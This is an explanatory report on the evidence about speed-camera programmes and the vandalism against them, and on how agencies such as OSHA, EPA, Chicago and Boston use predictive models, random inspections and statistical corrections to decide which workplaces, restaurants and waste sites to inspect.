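In Ottawa, compliance with the speed limit at the first camera sites had risen from 16% to 87% in four years. Global News reported that it fell to 62% one week after the cameras were switched off and to 41% after twelve weeks. The figures cover only six sites, and not all the replacement signs were in place. Other municipalities in the province also reported more speeding, according to The Pointer's *Feeling the need for speed* (2026).

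The data on deaths are much harder to interpret. Toronto had 25 fatal collisions from December 2025 to May 2026, compared with 16 to 25 in the same months of the previous four years. If the rate had stayed at the earlier average of about 20, there would still have been roughly a one in seven chance of 25 or more. Only two of the 25 collisions happened within 100 metres of a former camera site. Ontario's evidence therefore shows quite clearly that the cameras slowed drivers, but it is not yet enough to establish how many lives this saved.

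### Sabotage in France, Britain, Italy and Canada

France lowered the limit on many rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in July 2018, and the yellow-vest protests began that November. By January 2019, according to the interior minister, vandals had attacked about 60% of the country's fixed speed cameras. The government kept the programme and replaced the cameras. By the start of 2025, France had 4,029 devices, 1,519 of them on tall turrets. The newest models still go first to places where vandals struck in 2018 and 2019, according to ANTAI.

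Keeping the cameras working remains a problem. On average, 81.3% of the equipment was available in 2024, down from 87.8% the year before. With about 4,000 devices in total, about 750 were out of service at any time. Availability fell most among the movable cameras used at places such as roadworks, from 93.1% to 77.8%, while cameras in vehicles stayed at about 96%. ANTAI attributes the outages to both maintenance difficulties and vandalism but does not say how much each contributed, so these figures cannot be used to measure vandalism.

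In London, opponents of the emission zone cut camera cables, painted over lenses and stole equipment. The police recorded almost 1,000 thefts and acts of damage from April to October 2023, the months around the zone's expansion to outer London. The expansion went ahead on schedule, and Mayor Sadiq Khan, who had ordered it, won re-election in May 2024.

Starting in 2023, someone in northern Italy cut down speed cameras with an angle grinder. The press called the culprit Fleximan, and imitators followed. In April 2024 the government tightened the rules on where municipalities could put cameras. Politicians had been demanding this for years, so the sabotage may have made no difference. The Court of Cassation's ruling on uncertified cameras that month probably did more than the sabotage to undermine Italian speed fines.

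Toronto is the only place where sabotage came shortly before a ban. According to Seek Your Sounds, vandals cut down 17 cameras in two days, and Ford's campaign against the programme began in earnest soon afterwards. The camera on Parkside Drive was a frequent target. Wilson (2026) reports in *Speeding on this Toronto street up more than 500% after speed camera* that in July 2026, after the camera's removal, the number of vehicles travelling there at 60 km/h or more was up by over 500%. This figure covers a single street, where residents had long complained about speeding.

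### Why polls and votes disagree

Surveys often find that most respondents support cameras. In 2011, two-thirds of drivers in 14 large US cities with red-light cameras supported them. A 2025 survey by the motoring organisation CAA found that 73% of Ontario drivers supported speed cameras in places such as school zones, shortly before the province abolished them.

Public support for speed cameras depends heavily on where they are used. A 2016 survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety found that 56% of Americans supported them in school zones, compared with 45% on residential streets, 41% in urban areas and 35% on motorways. Someone who approves of a camera outside a school can, without contradicting themselves, vote against a programme that also covers main roads, or against a high fine.

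Cameras can also lose a local referendum despite majority support if their opponents are more likely to vote. In a city of 100,000 voters where 60% support cameras, if 25% of supporters and 45% of opponents vote, the cameras lose by 18,000 votes to 15,000. Such a difference in turnout is plausible, because people who have been fined have a personal grievance, while nobody can identify the crashes that cameras prevented. Sabotage requires even less support, since a few people with power tools can disable dozens of cameras.

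In a Minnesota study by Peterson and colleagues, nearly half of the participants who disliked speed cameras changed their view after researchers gave them more information and discussed high-risk places such as school zones and roadworks. These were guided sessions, whereas voters in a referendum campaign also hear the other side's arguments.

### Which programmes last

Several choices recur in programmes that have survived opposition. New York restricts speed cameras to school zones, fines only drivers more than 10 mph over the limit and has let its comptroller publish a critical audit. From 2000 to 2007 Britain, which still has speed cameras, let local partnerships recover camera costs from fines, but required the cameras to be conspicuous and the sites to have had a minimum number of deaths and serious injuries.

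Toronto's choices about how to run its speed cameras did not protect them, because the province had the power to end the programme. The city put most of the cameras near schools, spent the money on safety and had evidence that the cameras reduced speeding. In 2025 it was also reviewing its signs and the number of tickets at each site. France's cameras survived much more violent opposition, in part because the national government owned them and wanted to keep them.

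The threat of abolition may also lead to safeguards. Georgia's cameras gained clearer signs, a speed margin and spending rules because legislators were threatening to abolish them. That compromise can't be judged until after the local votes. An independent audit can even cause a programme to end sooner, and should do so if it finds as many wrongful tickets as the one in Baltimore did.

The US road agency FHWA (2024) recommended speed cameras for areas where speeding-related crashes are a problem, but withdrew the document in May 2025.

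Half a dozen well-known cases are too few to show which of at least five choices made the difference. A larger comparison is feasible, since PIRG counted 693 US communities with camera contracts or programmes in 2011. Researchers could record each community's signs, siting rules, speed margins, audits and use of revenue in that year, then check which communities still had cameras 15 years later. They would need to separate programmes that local voters ended from those that a state banned, because a city has far less control over a state ban.

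## Choosing which workplaces, restaurants and factories to inspect

Inspectors can visit only a small share of the premises they supervise. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the millions of workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. Many agencies still choose sites by rota, in response to complaints or on an inspector's judgement.

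### From past inspections to a ranked list

To build a targeting model, an agency first chooses a unit and a time window, such as one factory over the next year. It then assembles what it knew about each factory at the start of past years and the results of the inspections that followed. A program identifies which records tended to precede a violation and gives every factory a risk score for the coming year. If the agency can carry out 500 inspections, its inspectors visit the 500 factories with the highest scores. The usual measure of success is the hit rate, the share of inspections that find a violation.

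The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the University of Chicago built a model to predict which sites violate hazardous waste rules. Its inputs include each site's location, industry and record under waste, air and other environmental laws (Greenstone, 2018, *Using Predictive Analytics to Improve Inspection Targeting*). The presentation illustrates the method with decision trees, which sort sites using a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the site shipped more than five tons of waste. A random forest combines the results of many such trees. The team trained the model on data from 2000 to 2013 and tested it on violations in 2014, because testing it on the training years would overstate its accuracy.

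Past inspections are an imperfect guide to past violations. *Beyond Ads* (2021), a paper on algorithms in public policy, points out that two health inspectors can give the same restaurant drastically different scores. It warns that a model trained on such scores may send more inspections to the areas with the strictest inspectors.

Small samples can also make failure rates misleading. If 1 of 5 food samples fails in one city and 15 of 100 fail in another, the first city has the higher failure rate, but the evidence against it is much weaker. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions*, built a model that forecasts food risks in Chinese cities a month ahead. To account for sample size, they trained it partly on rankings by the lower end of the Wilson interval. That lower end is about 4% for the first city above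 and 9% for the second, so the second ranks as riskier.

### Violations, harm and preventable harm

An agency also has to decide what the model should predict. Data Science for Social Good, a fellowship programme that worked on an early EPA model, found that 30% of hazardous waste inspections identified a violation and that about 26% of those inspections led to formal enforcement. The team could therefore try to find as many violations as possible, or concentrate on the 8% or so of inspections that led to formal enforcement. The model that EPA later tested predicts severe violations.

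Neither outcome directly measures harm, and a site with a lot of harm is not always one where an inspection would help. Suppose a labour inspectorate can visit two of these six factories. (The figures are invented, and the injuries are those expected over five years.)

| Factory | Expected violations | Expected serious injuries | Reduction from an inspection | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
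| A | 9 | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 10% | 0.6 |
| C | 4 | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| D | 3 | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| E | 2 | 12 | 25% | 3.0 |
| F | 1 | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |

Ranking by violations selects A and B, ranking by injuries selects C and D, and ranking by injuries that inspection would prevent selects E and F. Inspecting A and B finds 16 violations but prevents only 0.8 injuries, compared with 1.6 for C and D and 5.0 for E and F. Perhaps most injuries at factory C come from heavy lifting that no rule prohibits, while factory E only needs guards on its machines.

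The reduction from an inspection is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because nobody can observe the same factory both with and without a visit. Comparing inspected factories with the rest would be misleading unless the agency assigned inspections at random, since inspectors otherwise tend to go to the more dangerous ones.

### Randomly assigned workplace inspections

Under a programme that ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA assigned some inspections at random. It surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could inspect, and software picked that many at random.

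*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this lottery as an experiment. Its sample from the 2001–2010 lists contained 6,977 cases that the software assigned to inspection and 9,164 that it did not. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

The study counted employer-reported injuries that caused days away from work. An inspection might improve an employer's record-keeping, which would hide part of the benefit, or encourage under-reporting, which would exaggerate it. Johnson and colleagues chose serious injuries partly because employers report them more reliably. About 15% of cases had no later injury data, but the share was almost the same in both groups.

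Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They then simulated OSHA carrying out the same number of inspections at different workplaces. Targeting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices did. Targeting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Either approach could have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

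No OSHA office followed these rules during the study, so the benefits are simulated. The researchers found similar benefits when they built the rules from 2001–2006 data alone and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, which gives the simulation some support. All these workplaces already had unusually high injury rates, so the results may not apply to an ordinary office or shop. Employers might also report fewer injuries if they learned that reporting many would lead to an inspection.

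Other agencies without experimental data may get most of the benefit by ranking sites by expected harm, because the gap between the two simulated approaches was small. Predicting injuries requires only good records, while an agency would need something like OSHA's lottery to predict the effect of an inspection.

### The hazardous waste experiment

EPA's hazardous waste model improved the hit rate by about half on historical data, but the UChicago Energy & Environment Lab's *Increasing Inspection Efficiency using Machine Learning* reports that regulators remained unconvinced. Their doubt was reasonable because the data covered only the small share of sites that EPA had chosen to inspect. The lab proposed testing the model directly against EPA staff.

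*Are Inspections Going to Waste?* (Meckel, 2019) describes an experiment on large quantity generators, the sites that produce the most hazardous waste. Over several years, EPA staff chose half of the facilities to inspect and a model chose the other half. By October 2018, inspectors had found severe violations at 22% of the sites EPA staff chose and 40% of those the model chose.

That is an increase of 82%, the figure the lab still uses. *Can Machine Learning Improve the Environment?*, the paper on the experiment, reports 79%. Both figures are increases in the share of inspections that found severe violations. The experiment did not measure how much pollution was prevented, so its results are less directly useful than those of the OSHA study.

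Greenstone's presentation does not give the number of test inspections, so the precision of the preliminary result is hard to judge. If there were 100 inspections in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference of 18 percentage points would be about 5 to 31 points. The model would probably still be better, but perhaps by much less than 18 points.

Greenstone calculated that if EPA had used the model for all of its roughly 1,190 hazardous waste inspections in 2017, it could have found 214 more severe violators, or found as many as it did with 535 fewer inspections. Both calculations assume that the hit rate stays at 40%. It would probably fall as inspectors moved down the list, so these are best read as upper estimates.

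EPA and the states are supposed to inspect all large generators over time, which limits how much a model can change the choice of sites. From 2020 to 2024 they inspected 5,499 of 6,827 (81%) and found violations at 4,661, according to Borst (2026) in *Watchdog*. A ranking therefore mainly affects which of these sites get an early visit and which are among the fifth that inspectors never reach. Because 85% of the inspected sites had violations, a model that predicted whether a site had any violation would hardly distinguish between them.

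### Chicago's reordered inspections

Chicago used a model to change the order of its restaurant inspections. It had about three dozen inspectors for 16,000 food establishments, and roughly 15% of inspections found a critical violation, according to CityLab's *Chicago Is Predicting Food Safety Violations. Why Aren't Other Cities?* (2016).

The city evaluated the model on two months of ordinary inspections. Route Fifty's *How Chicago Is Catching Restaurant Health Violations Faster* (2015) reported that inspectors visited 1,637 establishments and found critical violations at 258. They found 141 of these in the first month, and would have found 178 if they had followed the model's order. According to the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, they would have found violations about a week earlier on average.

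A random order would have put about 129 of the 258 violators in the first half of the inspections. The inspectors' usual order put 12 more than that in the first half, and the model's order would have put 49 more. But this was a simulation that assumed an inspector would have found the same violation several weeks earlier. That assumption is plausible for a chronic mouse problem, but much less so for a fridge that broke down the day before the visit.

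Chicago began using a forecasting model to schedule food inspections in 2015 and published the model's code and training data. This allowed Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic to examine the model independently in *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019).

### Boston's contest and field study

Boston obtained its models through a public contest, described in *Crowdsourcing City Government* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2016). Entrants received nearly 35,000 past inspection records, along with linked reviews from the website Yelp, which also paid the $5,000 in prize money. More than 700 people signed up, and 23 submitted final algorithms. The organisers scored these on 364 restaurants that the city inspected over the following six weeks.

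Inspectors found violations worth 3,604 points, counting a minor violation as 1, a major one as 2 and a severe one as 5. The organisers estimated that inspectors could have found 5,406 points, or 50% more, by visiting the 364 restaurants that the winning algorithm ranked highest, and 32% more by using the runner-up's list. Both estimates are also partly simulated, because inspectors had not visited all the restaurants on those lists.

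A field study tested the idea in early 2016. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their own districts, and the city then gave them a shuffled list that combined their top choices with those of two algorithms. One algorithm, adapted from a contest entry, used inspection records and Yelp data, and the other ranked restaurants only by their average number of past violations.

In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) report that the restaurants inspectors had ranked highly scored an average of 8.2 points. Those picked by the complex algorithm scored 4.5 points more on average, and those picked by the simple average scored 4.0 more. The study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference between the two algorithms, but a city could calculate the simple average in a spreadsheet.

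Better record-keeping may also improve targeting without machine learning. *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026) suggests that electronic reporting by US water polluters helped states direct inspections towards plants that had recently broken the rules.

### Why inspectors override the rankings

Boston's inspectors did not have to follow the combined list, and mostly they preferred their own choices. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary draft on the same study, gives the details:

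| Who put the restaurant on the list | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| More than one of these | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

The restaurants on more than one list had the most violations, but inspectors visited fewer than a third of them. The 280 inspections averaged about 9.2 points. If inspectors had visited the same share of each group, the average would have been about 10.3, or 12% higher, assuming the skipped restaurants were like the ones they visited. That assumption is the study's main weakness, because the skipped restaurants may have been cleaner.

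The inspectors' most common objection, a sensible one, was that the algorithms ignored travel distance. But the researchers found that a restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one the inspector visited next. They also found little sign that inspectors prioritised overdue visits or more serious violations. Inspectors seem to have relied on their own ideas about which places are dirty. For example, the businesses they chose had been open for an average of seven years, compared with two or three for the algorithms' choices.

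Distrust of computers probably doesn't explain much, since the city had not told inspectors that algorithms produced some of the choices. Inspectors may also have had good reasons that the data did not capture. A manager in another city pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches. The algorithms also ranked restaurants serving ethnic cuisine higher than inspectors did, which some health departments would consider unfair.

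Boston kept experimenting with targeting for a few years, then returned to its old system. Its inspectors had a typical amount of freedom. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2023) interviewed 55 inspection departments for *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, and all of them gave inspectors considerable discretion. At one department described in the paper's earlier draft, 39% of the 36 inspectors had never used the recommendations they received.

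Officials can also accept a model's scores but use them crudely. In October 2024 the market regulator in China's Zhejiang province compared two plans in Hangzhou, each for 100 batches of food samples. Officials drew up one plan unaided and the other with risk scores for different types of premises. Eleven batches failed under the plan with scores and nine under the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

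Wang and colleagues noticed that officials had used the scores only as a cut-off. The officials took no samples from the types of premises with the lowest scores and 13 to 15 batches from each of the others. As a result, they sampled only 15 batches from farmers' markets, which had the highest score, compared with 37 in the plan made without the model. Across both plans, 19% of the batches from farmers' markets failed, compared with 7% of all other batches, so the markets' high score was justified.

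A trial proposed at EPA may provide a better test of how inspectors respond to predictions. EPA asked the Chicago researchers for a model to target air-pollution inspections, and they estimate that using it could almost double the rate at which inspectors detect violations. *The Robot Made Me Do It*, from the research network J-PAL, describes a randomised trial that would give inspectors access to the predictions in stages. The researchers plan to survey inspectors before and after, and to measure the effects on inspections and pollution. The trial was proposed in a funding round in winter 2026, and J-PAL, which funds such trials, has not reported results.

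### Which agencies use the models in 2026

EPA is the clearest case of routine use. The UChicago Energy & Environment Lab reports that the agency now uses the hazardous waste model to help select sites nationwide. In a strategy document, EPA (2025) still called enforcement targeting a "proof-of-concept model", but it relied on a list of AI uses retrieved in August 2024. EPA published a newer list in February 2026. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed that list and found that hazardous waste targeting was the only deployed use that EPA classed as high-impact.

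The US Food and Drug Administration announced in June 2025 that staff were using Elsa, a generative AI tool, to identify high-priority inspection targets. The announcement is evidence of some use, but it doesn't show how much the tool influences which sites are inspected or whether it increases the share of inspections that find violations.

Inspectorates elsewhere have adopted simpler scoring tools as well as machine learning. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency scores food plants with a risk model whose weights come largely from experts. Norway's labour inspectorate has given its inspectors a tool that sorts firms into risk groups. England's Environment Agency plans to replace routine, time-based inspections with a more risk-based approach that includes machine learning, according to Envirotec's *Environment Agency to deploy AI to target waste crime and non compliance* (2026).

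| Agency | Use of a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EPA, hazardous waste | Ranks large generators | In use nationwide in 2026 |
| EPA, air pollution | Predicts violations | Model built, trial of inspectors' use proposed |
| US Food and Drug Administration | Helps identify inspection targets | In use since 2025, extent unclear |
| Canadian Food Inspection Agency | Scores food plants | Adopted before 2026, mainly expert weights |
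| Norwegian labour inspectorate | Sorts firms into risk groups | Adopted before 2026, current extent unclear |
| Environment Agency, England | Targets waste and other inspections | Planned or being introduced |
| Zhejiang market regulator | Scores types of food premises | Field trial in 2024 |
| Chicago | Orders restaurant inspections | Deployed in 2015, current use unclear |
| Boston | Ranked restaurants | Abandoned |

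Adoption therefore appears patchier than the published results suggest. Two of the three US food and waste programmes with the best-known studies started using a model, but only EPA's is confirmed as active in 2026.

### What the inspector still decides

Agencies use risk scores to choose which sites to inspect, but the outcome of an inspection depends mostly on the inspector, who decides where to look, what counts as a violation and often whether to issue a warning or start formal enforcement. *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection* (2025), a field study in Wisconsin, notes that some inspectors may be lenient to avoid conflict or paperwork.

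The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* reported research by Ibanez and Toffel showing that inspectors cite 3.2% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. By the fifth inspection, that would be about 12% fewer than at the first. An agency that chooses better targets but schedules too many inspections per inspector each day could lose part of the gain.

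An agency can tolerate far more wrong selections than wrong fines, because a wrong selection takes up only some of a firm's working hours. The EPA experiment was a success even though 60% of the sites the model chose had no severe violation, but it would be a scandal if 60% of speeding fines went to innocent drivers.

A firm still has a harder time contesting its selection than a driver has contesting a fine. There is usually no formal decision to appeal, and the firm may not know it has a score. OSHA did not tell workplaces they were on its list until an inspector arrived unannounced and explained that their injury rate was relatively high. If an inspector finds a real violation, the firm can dispute the finding, but it will rarely escape a penalty by arguing that the agency should have inspected a competitor.

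In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can refuse an OSHA inspection unless the inspector has a warrant. The agency can get one by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A published cut-off for injury rates easily meets that standard. A random forest with thousands of inputs may also be neutral, but the agency would find it harder to explain why it ranked a particular factory near the top.

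Bergeson & Campbell, a US law firm, asks how EPA will record a model's influence on its inspection priorities and what chance companies will have to understand the results. An agency could address much of this by saving the model version, score and main inputs for each selected site, and any reason an inspector gave for departing from the list. It could withhold these records until after the visit so that firms do not learn in advance when to clean up.

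## Correcting for what inspections never see

An inspectorate has results only for the sites it visited. A model trained on those results can rank similar sites well and still be wrong about the rest. If the agency follows the model, next year's records will have the same gaps. Firms may also change their behaviour once they can guess when an inspector will come.

### What the records leave out

Let Y* be 1 if a site is breaking a rule, and Z be 1 if the agency inspected it. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the agency observes only Y = Z × Y*, which is zero for every uninspected site. Among sites with recorded characteristics X, the true violation rate is

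P(Y* = 1 | X) = P(Z = 1 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0 | X) × P(Y* = 1 | X, Z = 0)

The agency can calculate everything here except the last factor, the violation rate among sites it did not inspect. A model trained on its records estimates the rate among inspected sites. The two rates are equal only if, among sites with the same X, the choice of which to inspect was unrelated to violations. An inspector who enters a restaurant because of a bad smell breaks that condition, since the smell is not in the data.

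An agency learns the truth only about the cases it chose to inspect, which is known as the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had described a similar problem by 1983. If doctors confirm a disease only in selected patients, they will misjudge how accurate a diagnostic test is. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) uses the example of bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing them.

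### Two districts with the same violation rate

Suppose districts A and B each have 1,000 restaurants, and 20% of the restaurants in each break the rules. The agency happens to start with 300 inspections in A and 100 in B, so it finds 60 violations in A and 20 in B. It can make 400 inspections every year. (The figures are invented, and leave out chance variation.)

| Rule for the next year | Year 1 (A / B) | Year 2 | Year 3 | Gap |
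|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide inspections in proportion to violations found | 300 / 100 | 300 / 100 | 300 / 100 | Stays |
| Move 50 inspections to the district with more violations found | 300 / 100 | 350 / 50 | 400 / 0 | Grows |
| Divide inspections in proportion to the hit rate | 300 / 100 | 200 / 200 | 200 / 200 | Closes |

The first two rules create a feedback loop, in which the inspections a model selects produce its next training data, so early errors persist or grow. Using the hit rate solves the problem here only because the agency inspected B often enough to measure that rate. With just ten inspections there, it would have had an 11% chance of finding nothing, and if it had then stopped visiting B, it would never have discovered its mistake.

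*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same problem for police patrols. In its model, an officer visits one of two districts each day, with a probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. If the true crime rates are equal, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the starting counts. If the districts start with 60 and 20 recorded crimes, the first will probably end up with between 65% and 84% of the visits. If each starts with one, every split is equally likely.

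If the true rates are 10% and 11%, all visits eventually go to the second district, but the shift is extremely slow. Recorded crimes in the second district have to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio between the two districts' counts doubles. With rates of 10% and 20%, they have to grow only fourfold. For a real inspectorate, unequal starting records are therefore probably a bigger problem than small differences in true rates.

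Complaints from the public weaken the feedback loop because they also come from places that officers do not visit. Suppose the model gives equal weight to reported and discovered crimes, and the true crime rates are 10% in one district and 20% in another. The first district ends up with 27% of the visits, compared with 33% if visits matched the crime rates. But this assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime. If the true rates are equal and people in one district report twice as often, that district ends up with two-thirds of the visits, however little weight the model gives to reports.

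### What random inspections cost

The most reliable remedy is to reserve some inspections for sites drawn at random. In this invented example, an agency with 1,000 inspections draws 800 of its 1,000 highest-ranked sites and 200 of the other 10,000:

| Group | Sites | Inspected | Weight | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked high | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 1.25 | 320 | 400 |
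| All others | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Total | 11,000 | 1,000 | | 340 | 1,400 |

Inverse-probability weighting gives each inspected site a weight of 1 divided by its chance of inspection, so that it represents itself and similar sites that nobody visited. The hit rate is 34%, but the estimated violation rate among all sites is 12.7%. More than two-thirds of the violations are at sites that the model ranked low, which the agency could not have known from its targeted inspections.

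The 200 random visits found 20 violations, about 60 fewer than the agency would have found this year by visiting the 200 remaining high-ranked sites. The estimate for the low-ranked group is also rough, because 20 violations in 200 visits gives a 95% confidence interval of about 660 to 1,490 violations. Researchers working on customs checks have looked for exploratory strategies that miss fewer violations than a purely random draw.

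Weighting works only if every site has some chance of being inspected, and OSHA's lottery included only workplaces with high injury rates. Without a lottery, an agency has to estimate those chances from its records. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail even when the records contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that experts may never choose certain kinds of cases, which leaves nothing to reweight. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from the decisions on which experts consistently agree. This requires no extra inspections, but it could copy a prejudice that all the experts share.

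### Differences between inspectors, and bounds

An agency can sometimes learn about skipped sites by comparing officials who inspect different shares of similar sites. Suppose two managers each supervise 1,000 similar factories. One orders 300 inspections, which find 90 violations, and the other orders 500, which find 120. The 200 additional inspections find 30 more violations, so the sites that only the second manager would inspect have a hit rate of about 15%, compared with 30% for the first manager's sites.

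The comparison costs nothing, but it makes the strong assumptions that the second manager included every kind of site the first would have chosen and that both teams are equally strict. It also leaves out the 500 factories that neither manager would have inspected.

An agency unwilling to make such assumptions can still calculate bounds. If the agency in the earlier example had drawn no sites at random, it would know only that 340 of 1,000 inspected sites had violations. The other 10,000 could all be clean or all be in violation, so the overall rate would lie somewhere between 3% and 94%. Assuming that uninspected sites are on average no worse than inspected ones lowers the upper limit to 34%. That range is still wide, but it shows how much any more precise figure depends on assumptions.

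### Chicago's strict and lenient inspectors

Chicago's restaurant model used 16 variables, six of which identified groups of inspectors. The city had put inspectors with similar records into groups named after colours to protect their identities. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, compared how often each group reported a critical violation:

| Inspector group | All inspections | Restaurants that another group also inspected |
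|---|---|---|
| Purple | 40.8% | 40.2% |
| Blue | 25.5% | 25.2% |
| Orange | 13.8% | 15.1% |
| Green | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| Yellow | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Brown | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The second column is good evidence that the gap comes mainly from the inspectors. If purple inspectors simply visited dirtier restaurants, the gap should have shrunk when other groups visited the same places. A low rate can reflect a preference for helping owners fix problems on the spot rather than carelessness. *Beyond Ads* mentions similar variation among inspectors of workplaces, mines, nursing homes and nuclear plants.

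The model treated these differences as differences in risk. With everything else equal, a restaurant linked to a purple inspector had about 17 times the predicted odds of a critical violation of one linked to a brown inspector. A serious or critical violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by about 1.5 at most. Kannan and colleagues found that in the two-month test, the model put all 99 restaurants in the purple group among the first 234 of 1,637 inspections. Critical violations turned up at 43 of the 99, but that is roughly what purple inspectors report everywhere. (The two papers disagree on whether the variable identifies the previous inspector or the one making the visit.)

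The model therefore probably saved less than the week it appeared to save. The simulation moved strict inspectors' visits to the front of the schedule but left out what the other inspectors would do in the meantime. The date of a visit can also change its result. Kannan and colleagues found that temperature-related violations at chain restaurants were more common in warmer months.

The results after deployment are also inconclusive. If the model had helped inspectors catch problems earlier, inspections prompted by complaints should have found fewer violations. Kannan and colleagues compared the years before and after 2015 and found that hit rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. City staff said that changes to the inspection programme, made after feedback from the state, could explain the increase.

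The differences between inspectors also affected neighbourhoods. Purple inspectors made 98% of their visits in the centre and the two northern regions. Singh and colleagues simulated the model's schedule over 16 periods of 60 days and found that in two of the city's nine regions, inspectors would have detected critical violations at least ten days later than the city average. The effects by race and income were small.

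Retraining the model without the inspector variables reduced the disparity but did not remove it, because other variables partly reveal who inspects where. The city could do better with a simpler fix, giving each inspector the usual list of restaurants and using the model only to order it. This made detection times much more equal while keeping some of the gain in speed, and inspectors could follow the resulting schedule.

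Chicago had some protection from a feedback loop because it eventually inspects nearly every restaurant, so even low-ranked restaurants produce new data. Inspectors did not see the scores, but an inspector who noticed that a restaurant was scheduled early might still have looked harder for violations.

### Online reviews and biased complaints

Reviews and complaints could fill the gaps in inspection records, since customers go to restaurants that inspectors have not visited recently. *Where Not to Eat?* (Kang, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2013), an influential study of Seattle, reported that the words in Yelp reviews could distinguish dirty restaurants from clean ones with 83% accuracy.

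Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *Is Yelp Actually Cleaning Up the Restaurant Industry?*, obtained the original code and found that this result came from only 612 of about 13,000 inspections: the 306 with the worst scores and 306 with perfect scores. The program was never tested on restaurants with scores in between. The original researchers had also taken the inspections with perfect scores in file order, so the sample included many inspections of the same restaurants. A program could therefore do well by recognising a restaurant's name.

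| Test | Accuracy from review text | Accuracy from inspection history |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cases drawn at random | 69% | 71% |
| All inspections, averaged over clean and dirty | 62% | 67% |

Adding the Yelp data to a model that already used inspection history, cuisine and location did not reduce the prediction error. This fits the Boston field study, in which an algorithm with Yelp data did little better than a simple average of past violations.

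Reviews do contain some information. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors?* (2026) describes a New York study by Farronato and Zervas, who found that reviews help identify pests, spoiled food and temperature problems but reveal little about hygiene problems that customers cannot see. Both findings can be true if restaurants with visible problems usually have bad inspection records already. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), for example, still proposes using reviews to schedule visits.

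Complaints can also be biased. In Food Safety News (2019), Ho and Altenburger reported on more than 77,000 New York inspections linked to food-poisoning complaints, and on the Seattle reviews. Asian restaurants drew more complaints than others with the same inspection score. Customers are unlikely to have noticed risks that inspectors missed, because most of the risk is in the kitchen. Symptoms also usually take days to appear, but people tend to blame their last meal.

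Google tried to avoid that mistake with a system that combined users' searches about symptoms with the places they had recently visited. According to *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018), 52.3% of the restaurants it flagged were unsafe, compared with 22.7% of those inspected routinely. Kannan and colleagues point out that the system led to only 132 inspections, while Chicago made 9,495 routine ones over the same period. Such a system can only supplement routine inspections, and it misses people who do not share their location.

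### How fish sellers in Chile learned to avoid fines

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, worked with the government to randomise which street markets inspectors visited, how often they came and whether their schedule was predictable. Researchers posing as shoppers tried to buy hake, so the study could measure illegal sales that inspectors never saw.

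The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Predictable visits became less effective over time as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets. More surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones, because vendors learned from each visit where inspectors looked and began hiding the fish. According to a summary of *Slippery Fish*, they also froze more of it.

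In the study's model, additional inspections can backfire. Suppose, using invented amounts, that a vendor earns 10 from selling hake, the fine is 50 and hiding the fish costs 4. A vendor who does not know how to hide it stops selling once the chance of a visit exceeds 20%, because the expected fine then exceeds 10. A vendor who has learned to escape four fines in five keeps selling until the chance exceeds 60%. An agency that raises the chance from 10% to 30% would deter the first vendor but not the second, and vendors like the first gradually learn to hide their fish as inspectors visit them.

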